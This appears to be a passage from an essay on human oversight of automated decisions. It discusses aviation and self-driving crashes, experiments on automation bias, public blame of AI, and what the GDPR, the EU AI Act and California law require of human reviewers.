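One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised, and they stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes. Elish does not deny those mistakes, but she argues that people paid too little attention to a system that did the flying in easy conditions,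 gave the pilots little practice, and handed them control when flying was hardest.

A more recent prosecution shows how hard such cases are to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she deserved some blame. But Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking while its own computer was driving, and had relied on one person to watch an empty road for hours in case the computer failed. Vasquez's conviction did not hold anyone at Uber responsible for those choices.

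A reviewer can be blamed even when she did nothing wrong. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that when a system is much better than its users, outside observers such as managers may overestimate how much the users contributed. They may then blame a user for a bad result even though she was right to trust the system. Users may also interfere more than they should. An official who expects such blame has a reason to override good recommendations occasionally, so that she can later show she used her own judgment.

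Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they reassure the public about systems that may be unfit for use and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and then get approval from the public or its representatives.

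### How often people correct the machine

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. With no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured applicants of one race, people chose those applicants up to 90% of the time. Even then, an employer could truthfully have told a rejected applicant that a person had made the decision.

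Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. All received advice from a language model on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic reasoning scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

Jacob Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check a machine's suggestions for labelling images. Some participants had to correct any error they reported, while others only had to report it. Having to correct errors made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because finding a mistake meant extra work. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. This is worrying for a benefits office, where approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it may require a page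 of reasons. An agency that makes officials explain only their disagreements with the machine in effect discourages them from disagreeing.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Compared with people who worked alone, those with the assistant did 25 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Rewards and immediate feedback did not remove the harm from its wrong answers.

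None of these participants were deciding about a real applicant or patient, and people may be more careful when they are. The best evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a computer-generated score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the computer show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

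These staff had an advantage over most of the participants in the experiments, since they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. They could form their own view of the danger and notice when the score did not fit. An official who sees only a recommendation and a summary written by the same machine has nothing to check the recommendation against. The agency could help him by having him read the file and record his own view before he sees the recommendation. This takes longer, and he would sometimes override a correct recommendation, as Huq's probation officers did, but he would be answerable for a judgment he had reached himself.

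### Whom people blame, and what they want

Many people blame machines, though philosophers disagree about whether doing so is fitting. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments, each with 200 people, using the records of real defendants in Florida. Participants read about bail decisions. In one experiment a human or an AI advised the judge, and in the other a human or an AI made the decision. Participants then rated the adviser or decision-maker on eight kinds of responsibility.

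Respondents blamed the AI about as much as the human, and were about as willing to say it should compensate the people it had harmed. They also thought both should justify their decisions. But they were more inclined to give the human the duties that come before a decision, such as protecting the defendant's rights, and the authority to carry them out. Their answers therefore lend some support to the IBM slide's conclusion but not to its reasoning, since they thought the job belonged more to a human even though they held the machine to account about as much.

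It is hard to know how seriously to take people's blame of the AI. An AI that decides bail has no money to compensate anyone, so people who said it should pay may have meant that somebody should. Similarly, people who want the AI to justify itself might be satisfied if a court official justified the decision for it. The survey shows that people want reasons, but it doesn't show who they want to give them.

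Some of the same researchers later considered how a company might exploit this readiness to blame machines. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that explains its decisions may seem more capable of deserving blame, and so draw attention away from its developers. They also worry about explanations that tell people what they could have done differently. Someone who learns that she would have got a loan with a higher income may conclude that the refusal was her own fault, even if she had no real way to change her income. They support these claims mostly by argument, not by a direct test. If they are right, a letter explaining the benefits machine's decision could leave a claimant angry with the machine, or with herself, when her complaint should go to the agency.

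In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had people read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rate how fair they were. The proceedings varied in whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. Participants generally rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing and an understandable decision raised the AI's rating, and an AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered only one.

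Participants seem to have preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI would let people speak or understand their point of view mattered less. If so, much of the preference might disappear once people believed that machines decided more accurately. That would not surprise Volokh, but it is hard to reconcile with Dhami's report that offenders want a human judge even if he makes more errors. The offenders she studied had faced judges themselves, while these participants read about someone else's case, so their answers may reflect public confidence in courts more than what a defendant wants.

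### What the law requires of a human

Among laws on automated decisions, European law comes closest to requiring that a human decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision, but the human then only has to review what the machine decided. A legislature could also pass a law that lets a machine decide benefit claims, as long as the law included suitable safeguards.

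In December 2023, the European Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the machine's decision. The case concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an official's signature would not let an agency avoid Article 22 if the official nearly always did what the machine proposed. The experiments suggest that many officials would follow the machine this closely, so the agency should record how often its officials disagree with it and why.

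In February 2025 the court also ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The ruling did not require a human to reconsider the refusal.

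Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The machine can still decide in ordinary cases, as long as a human is able to review its decisions. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Whether the second person helps will depend on how separately the two work. Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as individuals to miss an automated aid's mistakes.

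Under Article 86 of the Act, someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The organisation must answer, but the Act does not require the person who explains the decision to have had any part in making it.

These rules will take effect later than the EU first planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86, which is in a separate chapter from the design duties, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it isn't clear how much use a claimant could make of it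 before December 2027.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone requires a person to take part in the decision. How much this protects a worker depends on what that person has to do, since a manager who approves every recommendation could claim that the AI did not act alone. Under a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, if an employer relied mainly on software to fire someone, a human reviewer would have had to examine the software's output and gather other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file and her managers' evaluations.

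| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in general | A human who decides |
| GDPR Article 22, if a contract or consent allows a machine decision | A human who reviews, if the person asks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A human who can review and override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the organisation |
| California's ban | A human who takes part in deciding |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of the machine's errors that human reviewers must catch. An agency could measure the share they do catch fairly easily. Airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of bags that don't contain them, and a benefits office could similarly slip a few files with known errors into each official's work.
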